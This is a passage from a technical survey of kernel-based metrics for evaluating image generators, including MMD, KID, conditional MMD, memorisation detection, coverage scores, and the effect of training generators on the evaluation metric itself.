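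Power depends on the number of features, even though that number doesn't appear in the variance formula for the estimate. Suppose the means are one standard deviation apart, the features are uncorrelated, and each set has 1,000 images. The power formula then gives 96% with 10 features, 30% with 100 and 8% with 2,048, which is barely above the 5% false alarm rate. The estimate that uses all pairs should do better, and real Inception features are correlated, so KID's power is probably higher than 8%.

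Wide bandwidths are a safe choice for detecting differences in the mean, but not for detecting every kind of difference. In Chen's experiments on altered Inception features, a test using a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth detected 85% of the shifts in the mean. The same test at 0.175 times the median bandwidth was weak on those shifts but detected 94% of the nonlinear dependencies between features.

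### Too much variety or too little

Squared MMD stays the same if we swap the real and generated images, so it can't tell a generator with too little variety from one with too much. Chen proposes a statistic called ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) to separate the two. Let U_real and U_gen be the sums of the similarities over all pairs within the m real images and within the n generated ones. ZID combines them in two ways:

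$$W = \frac{U_{\text{real}}}{m-1} + \frac{U_{\text{gen}}}{n-1}, \qquad D = U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{gen}}$$

W carries the same information as the squared MMD. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the total similarity over all pairs of pooled images, so whatever is not within the two sets must be between them. With N = m + n,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u = \frac{2(N-1)}{mn}\,\bigl(W - \mathbb{E}_0 W\bigr)$$

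where E₀W is the average of W over all shuffles. For the four cats and four dogs, each set has six pairs with similarity 1, so W = 6/3 + 6/3 = 4. The average over shuffles is 2.857, and 14/16 × (4 − 2.857) = 1, as in the table of deals.

The sign of D shows the direction of the difference, and a negative value means that the generated images are more alike than the real ones. With 100 images in each set, the expected value of D is about −1,238 for generator A, whose images are all cats, and about +1,238 for generator B, which adds cars.

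ZID calculates W and D for three measures of similarity: a Gaussian kernel at the median bandwidth, one at 0.175 times the median, and a measure based on which images are nearest neighbours. It standardises the six numbers, combines them so that one large value is enough to raise the score, and applies a permutation test to the result. The score grows with the number of images, so scores are comparable only between generators tested with the same number of images.

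Chen measured the power of the tests on real CIFAR-10 features with controlled changes, using 200 images in each set and 128 features per image.

| Change | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 97% |
| Random noise added | 7% | 7% | 68% |
| Mean shifted | 67% | 97% | 91% |
| Two of the ten classes removed | 93% | 88% | 85% |

KID is the best of the three at detecting a shift in the mean, but it almost never detects a small change in spread. In a separate experiment on artificial Gaussian data with 100 features and 100 samples, KID's power stayed below 25% for every reduction in spread from 5% to 25%. With 1,000 samples, its power to detect a 5% reduction was 8%, while FID's was 75%. A test that used both W and D with a Gaussian kernel reached 99% with 100 samples.

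This happens because, when the generated images are too alike, U_gen is higher than the shuffled average and U_real is lower. With many features, these two deviations nearly cancel in W but add up in D. The cubic kernel is therefore only part of KID's problem. When Chen kept only the three W values in ZID, its power to detect reduced spread on the CIFAR-10 features fell from 75% to 7%, although two of the three use Gaussian kernels. However, Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that a Gaussian MMD detected a uniform contraction of music and other features every time, so the result probably depends on the strength of the contraction and the number of samples.

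Chen tested ZID on real generators by varying the guidance of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, for six ImageNet classes with 500 images each. Stronger guidance makes the images more convincing but less varied. The table gives the results for one class, and its last column is ZID's signed measure of spread.

| Guidance | FID | KID | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 0.0149 | +41 (too much) |
| 2 | 20.2 | 0.0053 | −50 (too little) |
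| 4 | 27.7 | 0.0121 | −100 (too little) |
| 8 | 38.4 | 0.0216 | −148 (too little) |

In all six classes, the generated images varied too much at guidance 1 and too little at 2, 4 and 8. FID was nevertheless nearly the same at 1 and 8. Averaged over the classes, the images at guidance 2 were closest to the real ones by FID, KID and the ZID score, so even the best setting had too little variety. In two classes, however, KID and ZID were lowest at guidance 1, while FID was lowest at 2.

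SiT-XL/2, a related model with a different training objective, behaved similarly. Its images were too varied at guidance 1 in every class and not varied enough at 4, 8 and 16. At guidance 2, five classes had too little variety and ZID gave no direction for the sixth. ZID also gives no direction when its three similarity measures indicate different directions, as they did for a small CIFAR-10 diffusion model at 15 and 25 sampling steps.

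## What can be measured with only one real image per prompt?

Test sets for text-to-image models usually pair each caption with a single photograph. KID and CMMD compare the whole set of generated images with the whole set of photographs, so they don't depend on which image belongs to which prompt.

Suppose a test set uses the prompts "cat" and "dog" equally often, with matching photographs. One generator draws the right animal for each prompt, and another draws a dog for "cat" and a cat for "dog". Both make half cats and half dogs, like the photographs, so both have a pooled squared MMD of 0. Koo and colleagues give the same example for FID, which would also be close to zero for the generator that swaps the animals.

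### Scoring one prompt at a time

A kernel score needs only one real image, so we can compute it separately for each prompt. We generate several images for the prompt, take their average similarity to each other, and subtract twice their average similarity to the real image. We then average the results over all prompts. The table uses the same kernel as before, with a similarity of 1 between two images of the same animal and 0.5 between a cat and a dog.

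| Prompt | Correct generator | Swapped generator |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| "dog" | 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 |
| Average score | −1 | 0 |
| Pooled squared MMD | 0 | 0 |

Weather forecasters have long had this kind of data, since each day has its own forecast and only one outcome. Allen and colleagues add up kernel scores over such pairs of forecast and outcome. Gruber and Buettner mention that a question-answering dataset with one answer per question is enough to compute a kernel score but not an MMD.

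The first term of the score compares generated images with each other, so each prompt needs at least two. Generating one image per caption and measuring only its similarity to the photograph can favor the wrong generator. Suppose the prompt is "a pet", and 60% of real photographs with that caption show cats and the rest dogs. A generator that always makes cats has an average similarity of 0.8 to the photographs, while one with the right proportions has 0.76. The kernel score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with −0.6 for the first generator and −0.76 for the second.

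Generating more images per prompt also reduces the noise. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts like "a pet", real pets are half cats and half dogs, and the generator is perfect. The average score then has a standard deviation of 0.014 with two generated images per prompt and 0.005 with ten.

### The unknown constant

Let P_c and Q_c be the distributions of generated and real images for prompt c. Applying the identity between the kernel score and squared MMD to each prompt gives

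$$\mathbb{E}_c\,S(P_c, Q_c) = \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P_c, Q_c) - \mathbb{E}_c\,\lVert \mu_{Q_c} \rVert^2$$

The last term is the average similarity between two real images with the same prompt. It is the same for every generator, so it cancels when we take the difference between two generators. That difference is 1 for the correct and swapped generators. But with only one photograph per prompt, we have no such pairs, so we can't estimate the last term directly, and without it we don't know how far either generator is from perfect.

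For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 captions, half with photographs of cats and half with photographs of dogs. A generator makes half cats and half dogs for every caption, which gives it an average score of −0.75. The images and scores are the same whether or not the captions name the animal. If the captions leave the animal open, −0.75 is the best possible score and the generator is perfect. If each caption names the animal, the best possible score is −1 and the average squared distance is 0.25.

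When every image has similarity 1 to itself, as with a Gaussian kernel, the constant is at most 1, so the average squared distance is at most the average score plus 1. This bound is too loose to be much use with CMMD's kernel, because the constant could lie anywhere in a range of about 10 on CMMD's scale, while the CMMDs of the two Muse versions were both below 1.

For the same reason, the scores don't show which prompts a generator handles badly. A generator that draws a dog 10% of the time for "cat" scores −0.99 on that prompt, which is better than a perfect generator's −0.75 on "a pet".

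### Conditional MMD

The average squared distance in the identity is a form of conditional MMD, which compares how two distributions depend on an input such as a prompt. Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic (2026), in *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, bring three versions together in one framework. (They shorten the name to CMMD, but it has nothing to do with the CLIP metric.)

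- Level 0 compares the two mappings from inputs to mean embeddings directly, without weighting inputs by how often they occur.
- Level 1 takes the squared distance between the two mean embeddings for each input and averages over inputs. This is the version that corresponds to the average kernel score.
- Level 2 is the ordinary MMD between two distributions of pairs, such as (prompt, generated image) and (prompt, photograph).

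Level 2 needs a kernel on prompt-image pairs, usually the product of prompt similarity and image similarity. If "cat" and "dog" have prompt similarity s, the squared level 2 distance of the swapped generator is 0.5 × (1 − s). This is 0.5 when the kernel treats the prompts as unrelated, 0.1 when s = 0.8, and 0 when s = 1, where level 2 reduces to the pooled MMD. The squared level 1 distance is 1 in every case.

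Moskvichev and colleagues show that which model is best can depend on the level. In their example, three inputs occur 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, and there are two possible outcomes. The true probability of one outcome is 40% for the first input, 50% for the second and 60% for the third. The kernels equal 1 for identical items and 0 for all others.

| Model | Its probabilities | Level 0, squared | Level 1, squared | Level 2, squared |
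|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30%, 40%, 50% | **0.06** | 0.020 | 0.0092 |
| 2 | 30%, 50%, 80% | 0.10 | **0.014** | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 40%, 50%, 90% | 0.18 | 0.018 | **0.0018** |

Model 3 is badly wrong about the rarest input and right about the others. It ranks last at level 0, where all inputs count equally, and first at level 2, which in this example weights each input by the square of its frequency. Model 2 would rank first by average kernel score.

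*Evaluating Aleatoric Uncertainty via Conditional Generative Models* had already proposed levels 1 and 2 in 2022, under the names "average" and "joint" MMD. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) uses joint MMD.

### Borrowing photographs from similar prompts

Unlike the average kernel score, level 2 gives an actual distance even with one photograph per prompt. Given n prompts c₁, …, c_n, with one generated image xᵢ and one photograph yᵢ each, an unbiased estimate of its square is

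$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} k_c(c_i, c_j)\,\bigl[k(y_i, y_j) - 2\,k(x_i, y_j) + k(x_i, x_j)\bigr]$$

where k_c is the kernel on prompts. The photographs in each pair belong to different prompts, so the estimate relies on prompts that are similar but not identical. If all the prompts are different and k_c gives 0 to any two different prompts, the estimate is exactly 0 for every generator. A very broad k_c, on the other hand, brings back the problem with swapped prompts.

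Level 1 needs the mean embedding of the real images for each prompt. Moskvichev and colleagues estimate it by kernel regression, which combines the photographs from all prompts and gives more weight to those with similar prompts. For example, photographs for "a grey cat" and "a cat on a sofa" would help estimate the mean embedding for "a grey cat on a sofa". The method assumes that the distribution of images changes smoothly with the prompt, which they say may be hard to check. The standard estimator also inverts an n-by-n matrix for n captions, which takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 27 trillion for 30,000 captions.

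The experiments tested all three levels on handwritten digits, using the digit's label as the input. The false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%. When one set contained too many bright images, all three levels detected this almost every time, given enough images. Ten labels with many images each are a much easier case than thousands of captions with one photograph each.

Koo and colleagues' metric, cFreD, uses a Fréchet distance instead of a kernel. It treats the image features for each prompt as Gaussian and averages the Fréchet distance over prompts. It estimates the Gaussians from the covariances between text and image features across the whole test set, so each prompt's estimate also uses data from other prompts. Suppose one text feature and one image feature are both +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A generator that swaps cats and dogs then has an FID-style distance of 0 and a cFreD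 of (1 − (−1))² = 4.

On the HPDv2 prompts, cFreD had a squared correlation of 0.97 with human preferences, compared with 0.65 for the Fréchet distance that ignores the prompts. Both use DINOv2 features, so taking the prompt into account probably explains much of the gain. However, the comparison covers only ten sets of images.

### Noise, bias and variance

Training the same model again, from a different random start or on a different sample of data, gives a different generator. Gruber and Buettner therefore treat the generator P itself as random and split its expected kernel score into three parts:

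$$\mathbb{E}\,S(P, y) = \underbrace{-\lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\lVert \bar\mu - \mu_Q \rVert^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu_P - \bar\mu \rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here μ̄ is the average of the generators' mean embeddings over training runs. The noise is the constant that we can't estimate from one photograph per prompt. The bias and variance add up to the expected squared MMD. We can apply the split to each prompt separately.

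We can return to the prompt "a pet", where half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and compare two ways training might go wrong.

| What training produces | Noise | Bias | Variance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a generator that makes only cats | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Only cats in half the runs, only dogs in the other half | −0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Pooling images from several runs helps if the runs vary, but not if every run makes only cats, even though the expected scores are equal in both cases.

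For an ensemble, which pools images from n generators in equal shares, the variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_n = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Var} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

The covariance measures how far two generators in the ensemble err in the same direction. When it is zero, combining two generators halves the variance, which would improve the second row's expected score from −0.5 to −0.625. Allen and colleagues prove that, for any kernel and any outcome, an ensemble's kernel score is at least as good as the average score of its members. The decomposition also gives the size of this gain.

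Gruber and Buettner calculate the gain from an ensemble of successive versions of one model, saved during training. The variance was about 0.0052 and the covariance between members 0.0049, so even a very large ensemble would improve the expected score by only 0.0003. Such ensembles need no extra training runs, but their members make nearly the same errors.

We can estimate the variance without any real images. The estimate is the average similarity between images from the same model, minus the average similarity between images from different models. Gruber and Buettner recommend at least ten models, with at least as many images from each. Subtracting the variance estimate from the average score on a test set with one photograph per prompt leaves the bias plus the unknown constant. We can therefore tell which of two model designs has the lower bias, but not how large either bias is.

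### Twenty models of handwritten digits

Gruber and Buettner tested the decomposition on InfiMNIST, which produces an unlimited supply of slightly distorted handwritten digits. They drew 20 training sets of 60,000 images and trained a diffusion model on each. The models took a digit's label as input, much like a prompt with ten possible values. For each label, Gruber and Buettner generated 20 images per model and compared them using a Gaussian kernel on the pixels. Because they had many real images of each digit, they could also calculate the squared MMD for each label.

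The bias levelled off after about 10 passes through the training data and the variance after about 20. Across the digits, the correlation between variance and squared MMD was about 0.95 throughout training, so the models drew digits less accurately when they disagreed more about them. The correlation was about as high when the models shared one training set and differed only in their random start, which is a more realistic set-up for most developers.

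Some of this correlation follows from the decomposition. The expected squared MMD is the bias plus the variance, so when the bias is small, the squared MMD nearly equals the variance. The correlation of 0.95 therefore shows that the bias was small or rose with the variance in this experiment, not that disagreement between models reveals errors in general.

In their next experiment, Gruber and Buettner cut the digit 0 to about 1% of each training set. After about five passes through the data, the models stopped drawing 0s properly and the bias rose, but the variance kept falling because all the models had failed in a similar way. Judging the 0s by their variance would therefore have made them seem more reliable as they got worse.

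This pattern also appeared with two other kernels, but the evidence comes from a single digit. When the digits 2 and 3 were rare instead, with about 60 training images against about 6,000 for each other digit, the bias was higher than usual but the models didn't collapse.

### Kernel entropy

Most developers can't train 20 copies of a model. For a single model, Gruber and Buettner use the kernel entropy of the images it generates for one prompt. Kernel entropy is the negative of the average similarity between those images, so it is −1 for a generator that makes only cats and −0.75 for one that makes half cats and half dogs.

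In the digit experiment, the kernel entropy correlated strongly with the kernel score but not with the squared MMD. Gruber lists the lack of a theory for this correlation as an open problem. The correlation may arise partly because a perfect generator's expected score equals its kernel entropy. When models are good, both numbers therefore mainly reflect how varied the real images are. For example, a perfect generator would have an entropy and an expected score of −1 on "cat" and −0.75 on "a pet", although it makes no errors on either.

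Kernel entropy therefore can't distinguish an open-ended prompt from a confused model. A generator that draws half cats and half dogs has the same entropy whether the prompt is "a pet" or "cat". Statisticians call inherent variety in the outcomes aleatoric uncertainty and a model's lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Gruber links the noise term to aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between models to epistemic uncertainty.

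Whether higher kernel entropy goes with worse output also depends on the task. In a text-to-speech experiment, kernel entropy and kernel score had a strong negative correlation, because the model's output varied too little on the sentences where it performed worst. For question answering, higher entropy went with wrong answers, and kernel entropy on text features predicted errors better than the existing measures in almost all cases.

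### From digits to large models

Handwritten digits are an easy case for these methods. They are small, grey and centred, so pixel distances between images are fairly meaningful, which isn't true for photographs. There were only ten inputs, and all except the deliberately rare digits had thousands of training images, whereas many prompts for a large model describe scenes it never saw in training. Models trained on similar web data may also share many errors, which would appear in the bias but not in the variance.

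Gruber and Buettner also trained 12 GANs on 64 by 64 pixel images of celebrity faces. As the decomposition predicts, the ensemble beat the individual models at stages of training with high variance. This extends the result to colour photographs, but not to text prompts.

Work on larger models has mostly used other measures of uncertainty or used kernels for training. *EMoE* (2025) estimates uncertainty for each prompt from disagreement between expert components within a text-to-image diffusion model, before the image is finished. In one example, a Finnish translation of an English prompt had much higher uncertainty than the original. On two sets of captioned images, the estimates agreed with measures of image quality and how well images matched their prompts. Such a measure could still miss errors that all the experts share.

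Two other methods use the joint MMD over prompt-image pairs. *MMD Guidance* (2026) steers a diffusion model towards a set of reference images during generation, and gives more weight to references whose prompts resemble the current one. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trains a fast generator to match about 300,000 caption-image pairs from a slower model, FLUX.2 klein. It applies one Gaussian kernel to the image and caption features together, which is the same as multiplying a kernel on images by a kernel on captions.

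The slower model generated at least 150 images per prompt for 553 of its prompts. With that many reference images, the constant is easy to estimate, but the result measures distance from another generator's images rather than from photographs.

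## What can a low score fail to show?

A generator that stores its training images and outputs them at random can get a nearly perfect score with any kernel and any feature network. Its images are distributed almost like real ones, but none of them is new.

### Copied training images

A generator that only reproduces N stored training images can get a very low score. On average, its squared MMD from the real distribution equals the excess that N real images add to the biased estimate. For CMMD, this is at most about 10/N, or 0.0002 with 50,000 stored images, thousands of times smaller than the CMMD of either version of Muse.

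If the reference set is the training set, the copier's unbiased estimate averages slightly below zero, while a perfect generator's averages exactly zero. A held-out reference set, made of real images the generator never saw in training, removes that small advantage, but the copier still scores low. Comparing the copier's scores against the two reference sets wouldn't expose it either, since they differ by at most 0.0004.

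Most generators that copy do so only some of the time. If a share c of the images are copies and the others stay the same, the squared MMD is multiplied by (1 − c)². In an experiment described in *M3-Score*, replacing half of a diffusion model's brain scans with near-copies of the reference scans cut the squared MMD from 0.073 to 0.017, close to the 0.018 this rule predicts. Excellent new scans would have lowered it by about as much. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) also found that FID and MMD fall as the share of duplicated MRI scans rises, and recommends reporting a measure of memorisation alongside them.

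### Detecting copies

The simplest checks measure how far each generated image is from the training images. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) counts an image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as its second nearest. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) compares generated digits' distances to training digits with their distances to held-out digits. It found no sign of copying, but the check uses Inception features and would miss a copy that those features place as close to a held-out digit as to the training digit it copies.

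It is hard to know how small a distance counts as evidence of copying. Meehan and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out images do. A generator that makes only very typical images fails this test even if it copies nothing, because typical images are close to all real images. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) gives an example with points from a 10-dimensional normal distribution. A model that never saw the training points, but whose samples were 30% less spread out, got a z-score of −9.8, which counts as overwhelming evidence of copying under the 2020 test.

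Their alternative is to split the real images at random into a training set and a held-out set before training. After training, they count the generated images that almost coincide with a training image and subtract the number that almost coincide with a held-out one. A permutation test on the labels "training" and "held-out" then gives a p-value for the difference. If the generator has copied ten different training images and no held-out ones, shuffling the labels puts all ten on the training side only about once in 1,000 times. With five copies, this happens about once in 32 times, so the test can barely detect so few.

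In their experiments, small diffusion models trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images copied training images in 483 of 500 samples, and models trained on 1,000 images did so in two to six. The shuffling test flagged all four generators that copied heavily and none of the 24 that copied little or nothing, while the 2020 test flagged ten of those 24. When Majhi and Bagchi planted ten copies among 500 samples, their test detected them every time.

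The test needs the training images and a random split, so an outsider can't run it properly on most commercial models. It also detects only near-duplicates. Majhi and Bagchi used prompts known to make Stable Diffusion reproduce training images, and only 39 of the 1,826 results were pixel-level copies. Most of the other reproductions kept the layout of the original. Finding these requires a network trained to detect copies, and a set of ordinary captions to measure how similar an image normally is to its source.

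### Unrealistic images or missing variety

Half of the real images are dogs. Generator A makes only cats, and its squared MMD is 0.25. Another generator makes 50% cats, 15% dogs and 35% cars, and its squared MMD is 0.245. The two values are almost the same, even though the second generator's cars don't belong among the real images and everything Generator A makes does.

Coverage metrics try to measure the missing variety separately. The standard one gives each real image a neighbourhood sized by the distance to its nearest real neighbours, then counts the real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. A single generated image can therefore cover many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) matches each generated image to at most one real image, making as many pairs as possible. Its coverage score is the share of real images that are paired.

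It also measures two faults. The dropping score is the share of real images that have a generated neighbour but no partner, and the collapse score counts the generated images that lie in some neighbourhood but have no partner. The table applies all of this to ten real images, five cats and five dogs, assuming that each neighbourhood contains exactly the images of the same type.

| Ten generated images | Squared MMD | Standard coverage | Paired coverage | Dropping | Collapse |
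|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cats, 1 dog | 0.16 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 cats | 0.25 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 cats, 1 dog, 4 cars | 0.32 | 100% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the first row, one generated dog is enough for full standard coverage. In the second row, the dropping score is zero even though there are no generated dogs, because that score includes only real images with at least one generated neighbour. Readers therefore need the coverage score too.

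*CADMA* tested the method on sets with a known correct coverage, made by moving or replacing images in CIFAR-10 and in artificial data. The method's average error was 0.027, against 0.209 for standard coverage and 0.035 for the best competing method. Applied to a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, it showed that the GAN made too many red cars and no roosters. The pairing adds about 1% to the running time, but the results depend on the feature network and the size of the neighbourhoods. Copies of real images would also pair well with the originals, so a generator that copies would score well on coverage, as it would on MMD.

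In *Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods*, Ravuri, Rey and colleagues get similar information from mean embeddings. They look for weights on the real images that make their mean embedding match the generator's at a set of chosen points. For generator A, the weights of all the dogs would go to zero, identifying dogs as missing. They removed up to eight of the ten classes from copies of CIFAR-10 and found that the weights identified the missing classes better than standard coverage did. The method needs features in which no combination of the other classes can imitate a missing class. If the generator makes very strange images, there may be no suitable weights, and the generated images then need weights too.

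### Three scores for radiology

*M3-Score* (September 2026) reports realism, copying and variety separately for radiology images. It uses RadioDINO, a network trained on about 1.35 million medical scans, and takes each measure from a different layer:

- Fidelity is the squared MMD with five Gaussian kernels.
- The memorisation rate is the share of generated images that are closer to a real image than a typical real image is to its nearest real neighbour.
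- Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image closer than their fifth-nearest real neighbour.

The table compares four sets of 500 images with 500 real brain scans.

| Compared set | Squared MMD | Memorisation rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 48% | 97% |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 1% | 38% |
| Same model, half replaced by near-copies | 0.017 | 51% | 98% |
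| Weaker model | 0.216 | 0% | 0.2% |

The diffusion model's scans are hard to tell from real ones by eye, but they cover only 38% of the real scans. A reader can't infer this low coverage from the squared MMD of 0.073.

The memorisation rate is harder to use. *M3-Score* lists lower as better, but real scans of other patients have a rate of 48%, because about half of real scans are closer to a real neighbour than the median distance. A perfect generator would have the same rate, so a generator's rate has to be compared with that of held-out scans. The diffusion model's 1% is good evidence against large-scale copying, but it also reflects how far its scans are from any real scan.

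Choosing a suitable network seems to help. When scans were ranked by distance from the average real scan, RadioDINO features placed a diffusion model's scan further away than a real one 82% of the time, compared with 56% for Inception-v3 and 58% for CLIP. However, real scans with a black square in the middle had a squared MMD of 0.044, which put them closer to the reference than the diffusion model's plausible scans. *M3-Score* treats this as robustness to artefacts, but it is a concern if a generator leaves out tissue. FID scored the damaged scans as much worse than the diffusion model's (213 against 68).

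The whole evaluation takes about eight seconds for 500 images. It is meant only for the kinds of scan RadioDINO was trained on, mainly CT and MRI.

### Close to which images?

A generator at zero distance from the reference set also matches its biases. If half of all pets are dogs but 90% of the reference photographs show cats, a generator with the true proportions has a squared MMD of 0.16, while one that makes 90% cats has a squared MMD of 0.

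Collections of real images have this problem too. When *M3-Score* selected brain scans in order of filename, its two sets of real scans came from different hospitals, and the metric detected a difference between them. The difference disappeared when each set had one scan per patient, with patients in random order. Sampling this way is easy if the records identify patients, but the number of independent images can't exceed the number of patients.

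Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, studied how the reference set affects a metric's scores. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 15 to 50 denoising steps, and compared them with six collections of real or curated images. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. FID improved with more steps for two collections of faces, but got worse for COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

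They described each collection by its density, meaning how close its images are to their neighbours in feature space. Density explained 71% of the variation in these trends across collections. When they replaced the Fréchet distance with KID's MMD, density explained 76%, so kernel metrics don't avoid the problem. They didn't test a Gaussian kernel.

These percentages are uncertain because they come from only six collections and one generator. Density also mostly separates the face collections from the others. MJHQ-30K, a collection of Midjourney images, is less dense than COCO, but its trend lies between those of COCO and the face collections.

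The pattern may have a harmless explanation. For Flickr30K and COCO, FID followed the variety of the generated images more closely than their realism, and a distance between distributions should get worse when variety falls. Lee and Pak recommend using dense reference sets, such as faces, or reporting the density next to the score. The first option greatly narrows the evaluation, since results on faces are weak evidence of how well a general-purpose generator draws anything else.

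The reference set can also conflict with the user's request, as when the maps that *SF-Flow* must follow specify more pores than the reference images contain. A distance between whole sets ignores whether each image follows its own map, just as it ignores swapped prompts. *SF-Flow* (November 2026) therefore limits both the MMD and how far the coarse structure of each image may depart from its map. The table gives results for X-ray images of concrete, whose maps show pores, paste and a main structure.

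| Limits during generation | FID | Pore pixels wrong | Main-structure pixels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD only | 9.3 | 95% | 45% |
| Map only | 71.6 | 6% | 2% |
| Both | 14.6 | 6% | 2% |

With the MMD limit alone, the images look right as a set, but nearly all of their pores are in the wrong place. Adding the map limit raises FID from 9.3 to 14.6 and doesn't control details narrower than about seven pixels, such as small pores. *SF-Flow* also cites a 2018 experiment in which changing how common tumours were in the target images made a translation model add or remove tumour-like features in brain scans.

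### Selecting and training on the score

Choosing the best of many generators by their scores makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose we have 20 equally good versions of generator B, each with a squared MMD of 0.125, and score 1,000 images from each against the same real images. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates is about 0.103. Scoring the winner again with new generated and real images removes this error.

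New images don't help if the generator has learned to exploit the metric. Yang, Geng and colleagues (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, 2026) trained ImageNet generators directly on the Fréchet distance, using several feature networks in turn, then measured every generator with every network. The table gives each generator's distance from the training photographs divided by the distance for real validation photographs, so 1 means the generated images are as close as new real photographs. SigLIP2, like CLIP, was trained on images with captions. None of these generators was trained on CLIP features.

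| Features used in training | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1.98 | 10.1 | 13.8 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 | 21.1 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.1 | 10.9 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 4.60 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.56 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

Training on Inception features brought FID down to 0.81, below the 1.68 of real validation photographs, but on the other four networks the generated images were still 7 to 26 times as far away as real ones. Training on SigLIP2 improved the results on DINOv2, MAE and CLIP but raised FID from 3.31 to 7.71, so anyone judging by FID alone would have rejected that generator.

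In one run by Yang and colleagues, which used a Fréchet distance, FID improved from 3.31 to 1.22 while the average over six networks became worse than before training. The same can happen with an MMD. A generator trained on KID has nothing left to correct once the first three moments match, and noise images can match the first two and still get an excellent KID.

Yang and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of images. The raters preferred images from the generators trained on the three-network combination to those from the original generators, so some of the improvement was real. But they preferred real photographs to the best generator's images. The comparison didn't include the generator trained on Inception features alone, so the claim that this generator doesn't make the best images rests on the researchers' own inspection and on the other networks.

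The same question applies to recent methods that train with kernels. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* trained a generator with a Gaussian-kernel MMD on several networks and evaluated it with a different distance on 14 networks, four of which were not used in training. The generator had the best average but scored worse than another generator on one of those four. PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences, rated its images above real photographs. People in the other study preferred the real photographs, so a preference model is a doubtful substitute for human raters.

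*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) also checks its results on three networks left out of training, where a generator trained without any Fréchet distance beat the Fréchet-trained ones. *AdvFD* (2026) instead keeps updating the feature network during training to find differences that the generator hasn't yet fixed, as MMD GANs did, and reports better results on networks left out of training. However, this makes training adversarial again, with a second network to train alongside the generator.

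A model trained with a kernel score can sometimes still be evaluated with one. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) uses energy and kernel scores to train a diffusion model to predict which clean images could have produced a noisy one. Each noisy training image is paired with one clean image, which is all that a kernel score needs. KID or CMMD can be used to evaluate such a model, because their features and kernels weren't part of its training.

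Leaving networks out of training works only until developers choose between generators by their results on those networks, because the generators are then selected on the score again. Networks that learned from similar data may also share blind spots, as CLIP and SigLIP2 probably do. Human raters don't have this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and they judge variety poorly.
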